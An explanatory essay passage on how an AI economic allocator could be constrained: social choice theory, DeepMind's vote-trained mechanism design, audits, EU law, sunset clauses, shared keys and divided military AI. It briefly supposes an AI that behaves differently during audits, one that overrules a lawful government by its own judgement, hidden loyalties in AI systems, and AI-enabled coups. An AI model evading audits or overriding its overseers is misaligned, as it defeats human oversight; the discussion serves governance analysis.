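A more modest approach would fix only a few rules, such as a ban on seizing power by force, perhaps with an expiry date, and leave everything else open to votes. That would give up much less than locking in a whole constitution. But MacAskill warns that even a minimal set of norms could lead step by step to much more thorough lock-in, and an AGI powerful enough to stop every coup could also enforce many other rules.

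## How an allocating authority could be limited

An allocator with a bad goal can do great harm while following every rule, so limiting it starts with who chooses the goal. The public could choose it, but people disagree, and there is no neutral way to combine their conflicting views into one objective function.

### Three voters who go round in circles

Suppose three voters have to decide how an automated economy should use some spare energy.

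| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Housing | Health | Research |
| Voter 2 | Health | Research | Housing |
| Voter 3 | Research | Housing | Health |

Housing beats health by two votes to one, health beats research, and research beats housing. Whichever option is chosen, two of the three voters would prefer another. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes. If housing faces health first and the winner faces research, research wins. If health faces research first and the winner faces housing, housing wins. An AI that only drafted the agenda could therefore pick the result.

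In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a method that would turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking and meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always gives a consistent ranking, never a cycle.
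- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

No method meets all five conditions, but a society can give up one of them. Some writers conclude instead that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Many voting systems give up the fourth condition. If voters award points for first place, second place and so on, they can help their favourite by dishonestly ranking its main rival last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that some voting rules are hard to cheat because the necessary calculation is difficult. AI assistants might make that calculation easier for voters.

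Cycles also disappear when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Tax rates may work like this. If five voters want rates of 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 per cent, then 30 per cent beats any other rate, because a majority will oppose any move up or down from it. People could also grade the options instead of ranking them, with the highest median grade winning. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions, adapted for grades, but it only works well if "good" means roughly the same to everyone.

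### Whose gain is bigger

A planner could try to avoid voting by measuring how much each person gains from a plan and adding up the gains. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

Suppose there is enough spare heat for one of two flats. Dora says it would raise her comfort from 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Emil says it would raise his from 3 to 6. Emil reports the larger gain, but if each of Dora's points stands for twice as much comfort as one of his, the heat should go to her. Dora would make the same choices in either case, so no amount of data about her choices can show who would gain more.

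The planner could score everyone's best possible outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. It would then have to treat someone happy with cheap food and someone happy only with caviar as equally well off once each had their favourite, and it would spend far more on the caviar eater. Or it could measure things anyone can check, such as room temperature or years of healthy life. This seems the best approach for basic needs, but somebody still has to decide what to measure and how much each thing counts.

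A formula that sounds fair can have odd results. Salesforce's AI Economist set taxes in a simulated economy, aiming to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design* that it set tax rates above 50 per cent at every level of income, and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Few politicians would campaign on those rates, even though the revenue was shared out equally.

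### Four numbers for voters to set

Parson tries to make the choice of goal simple enough for democratic politics. His planner, Max, might not need a full definition of social welfare if it only corrected prices for pollution and market power, but it would need one as soon as it treated rich and poor buyers differently.

The first half of his proposal is to give each person a private AI assistant, "Mini-Max", to learn what they want on reflection. It might learn, for example, that someone who buys cigarettes every day wishes they could stop. Max, the central allocator, could then raise the price that person pays for cigarettes, but not ban them. Mini-Max would pass on only what Max needed to know and keep the rest private. This would limit what the centre knew, as long as the centre didn't also supply or control the assistants.

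Then voters or their representatives would set four numbers:

1. how much extra weight to give the worst-off
2. how much weight to give the future
3. how cautious to be when outcomes are uncertain
4. how much consumption counts compared with other things, such as the environment.

Parson expects the last number to largely determine how much the economy produces. The others also matter a great deal. Suppose one plan gives Dora 100 and Emil 20, and another gives them 70 and 30. Adding the incomes favours the first plan, by 120 to 100. Multiplying them, which gives more weight to the poorer person, favours the second, by 2,100 to 2,000. A benefit worth 100 in 50 years' time counts as 61 today if the planner discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, but only 9 at 5 per cent.

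A legislature could write these numbers into law and revise them regularly, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set them. Each number lies on a single scale, so voting on them one at a time would often avoid cycles, but votes on packages of all four could still produce them. Parson's scheme also assumes that the assistants' reports are comparable, so before anyone voted, somebody would have to decide whether Dora's points are worth more than Emil's.

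### A rule that learned to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained an AI to design whatever rule for sharing money would win the most votes. They did not give it a definition of fairness.

In their online game, four players received coins in each of ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among them. One player always received 10 coins a round, while the other three each received between 2 and 10. Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins, and three traditional rules would divide it like this:

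| Rule | Richest player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Everyone gets back what they put in, plus 60 per cent | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Shares depend on what fraction of their coins people put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 of it back, so people stop contributing. The second rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the third, the richest player in this example loses money by contributing, and in the experiment rich players held back coins when the others had much less.

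The researchers first recorded how people played and trained simulated players to imitate them. The AI then tried rules on the simulated players and learned which ones won votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted on which rule to play under again for more money.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
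|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Everyone gets back what they put in, plus 60 per cent | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on what fraction of their coins people put in | 54.5% |
| A rule that an AI designed for purely self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees had about an hour of training and earned £2 for every vote they won. The winning rule resembled the third traditional rule, but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. When players' starting coins were most unequal, it did not reliably beat the third rule (47.4 per cent of the vote).

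The experiment shows that an AI can find a popular rule without anyone telling it what fairness is. But Koster and colleagues still chose the AI's goal when they decided to count votes by simple majority, and they acknowledge that this could let a majority mistreat a minority. The rich player in the game had some protection because they could stop contributing. That happened under the rule designed for purely self-interested players, which gave most of the money to the poorer three, and the rule failed as a result. A minority in a fully automated economy would not have this protection, because it would have no contribution to withhold.

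Koster and colleagues say their results do not support government by AI, and they want elected people to decide which policies to carry out. They also gave the AI no memory, so its rule was easier to explain and it could not track any player's past behaviour.

Later experiments relied less on the researchers' own ideas. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an AI that started with a random rule and, after about seven cycles of human votes and retraining, beat the rules researchers had designed. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had an AI hand out resources from a shared pool that shrank unless people put something back. It maximised the players' total return instead of their votes. In an example from the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a simple rule of rewarding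 people in proportion to what they returned left three of the four players trapped in poverty. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this work to networks in which every person also runs a local pool.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know an AI is learning from them may change their behaviour to influence the rule it learns. They also call training on votes a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out debate, institutions and elected leaders. Players could only choose between two rules and could not propose another.

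### Rights that the goal can't override

If a popular goal can still harm a minority, people need some protection that does not depend on the goal. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 why adding rights to the planner's calculation may not be enough. In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, could each read a scandalous novel. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to read it instead. If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that only Prude read it. A planner that always gave people what they unanimously preferred would make Prude read it. Critics think Sen defined rights badly, but his example suggests that a right has to limit what the planner may do, even when violating the right would please everyone.

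A guaranteed entitlement to food and housing stops an allocator from starving its critics. In 2019, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that job centres could not cut basic benefits by more than 30 per cent to punish people who refused work, because everyone has a right to a decent minimum. But a guaranteed sum of money is weak protection if the allocator also sets each person's prices. Guaranteeing specific goods, or the same prices for everyone, would be safer. No guarantee can make up for a failed harvest, so the law should also set out how to share a shortage.

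### Setting, running and checking the system

Parliament could set the allocator's goal, an agency could run the system, and an independent auditor could check it. This would make it harder for the agency to quietly change the goal or punish particular people.

If the system secretly overcharges one person in 1,000, an auditor who checks 500 accounts at random has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one victim. Checking 5,000 accounts raises the chance to more than 99 per cent. This works only if the auditor can recognise an unfair price and chooses the accounts without warning. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI system could also change its behaviour during an audit, and much more subtly, so auditors would need access to the system people actually use, including its code and records.

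Separation also fails if one person appoints all three bodies, or if the auditor can report a problem but nobody has to fix it.

New York City's experience with audits is discouraging. Since 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to publish independent bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders can't easily tell because the law largely lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

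State laws on the most advanced AI have so far focused on disclosure. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most advanced AI, takes effect in January 2027.

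### A right to leave

If an allocator has a bad goal, rival allocators protect people better than an auditor can, because people can leave without having to prove that anyone broke a rule. But if moving costs a family two years' income, their allocator can give them 10 per cent less than a rival would, and they would still need 20 years to recover the cost of leaving. Letting people take their entitlements with them would make this kind of exploitation harder.

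Parson's design conflicts with this protection, because Max needs exclusive authority over the transactions it covers. He suggests that small communities could try Max first and that people could choose whether to join. A right to leave would suit such an experiment, but it would become less useful as more communities joined.

### Explanations and appeals

European law already gives people some rights against automated decisions. Under the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, a company or public body generally can't let a computer alone make a decision that seriously affects someone. The law makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law allows, all with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as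 an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that score people on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. An AI that charged people more for groceries because they had signed a petition would almost certainly break this rule. But the Act covers only AI, so clerks could still keep a blacklist by hand. It would also allow a single allocator that treated everyone alike.

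The Act also classes as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, as well as systems that judge people's creditworthiness. Such systems need human oversight, records and risk checks. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for these systems.

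Appeals work best against individual mistakes. Suppose a system that serves 10 million people wrongly cuts the rations of 100,000 of them, and 5,000 appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, the other 95,000 get nothing back. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch benefits scandal both lasted for years although people could appeal. It would help if a successful appeal counted for everyone in the same position, and if rations continued until a court had decided.

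In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) criticise European law for focusing on individual rights and particular uses of AI, which they think leaves too little scrutiny of who controls the underlying systems. They propose treating advanced AI as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and companies, and dividing authority so that each can check the others. Their criticism is sound, since someone with a perfect right of appeal could still depend entirely on one supplier. But calling AI a separate power could distract attention from the people who own it.

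### Expiry dates and shared keys

A sunset clause ends an authority's powers on a fixed date unless a legislature renews them. This is useful when a government takes emergency powers, because supporters have to win another vote to keep them. But legislatures often renew such powers. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the American Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. An allocator would be even harder to end if people would go hungry without it. The vote would be a real choice only if another system were ready to take over.

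Major decisions, such as cutting off a region's energy, could also require several people's consent. Suppose three of five key-holders must agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single key-holder. The requirement could block an urgent decision, however. If each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, there is about a 0.9 per cent chance that too few can be reached to approve it. Both 0.9 per cent figures apply only if the key-holders are independent of one another. If one ruler appointed all five, shared keys would add little protection.

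### Machines that obey the law

All of these limits depend on enforcement. If AI systems enforce them, it matters whether those systems obey the law or a person. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup or insert secret loyalties into other systems. An AI system trained this way could refuse an illegal order, as soldiers sometimes have.

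But rulers can change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even ones that broke the constitution. The Nazis had already arrested many opposition members, and stormtroopers surrounded the building during the vote. A robot police force that obeyed whatever was officially law would have served Hitler from then on. To refuse, it would have had to judge whether parliament had voted freely. People may not want machines to make that judgement, since a machine that judged wrongly might overrule a lawful government.

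OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It tells them to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains answerable to courts and elections, and acts openly. These instructions could stop a casual attempt to use the models to seize power. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them, and a company that wanted to break its promise could train another model without them.

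A government can also replace a supplier that refuses its demands. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several companies, so that one supplier's hidden loyalties can't spread through the whole army. That advice is sensible, but having several suppliers also makes it easier to replace one that refuses.

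On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Outside auditors might notice if an executive misused a company's most powerful systems. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Trump also said that he would choose the person who oversees it, which makes it a poor safeguard against misuse by a president.

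### If the allocator also controls the police

Most of these limits become much weaker once the same authority controls both the goods and the people or machines that enforce the law.

| Limit | What the authority could do | What might still help |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Arrest or replace them | Evidence they had already published or sent abroad |
| Guaranteed rations | Stop delivering them | Food, solar panels and tools that people keep at home |
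| Rivals and a right to leave | Close the borders and seize rival firms | Rivals that can defend themselves |
| Appeals | Ignore the courts | Officials who refuse to act against a ruling |
| Expiry dates | Stay in power | Machines that shut down without fresh permission, until someone changes their software |
| Shared keys | Threaten the key-holders or remove the locks | Keys that people hold beyond its reach |
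| Machines bound by law | Retrain or replace them | Machines that refuse before it can do so |

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It argues that the safeguards are still worth having, because a leader would need other people's agreement to remove some of them, and leaders may never consider a coup if they don't see an easy opportunity.

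Control of enforcement is therefore best divided before anyone has all of it. Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. An even split may not prevent this, because a small force can take power if the others can't respond in time. If three commanders each controlled a third of the robots, each would also need separate communications, energy and repair shops. Otherwise, whoever controlled those could keep two of the commanders from responding while the third took power. An allocator that distributed energy and spare parts to all three could do this even if it commanded no robots.
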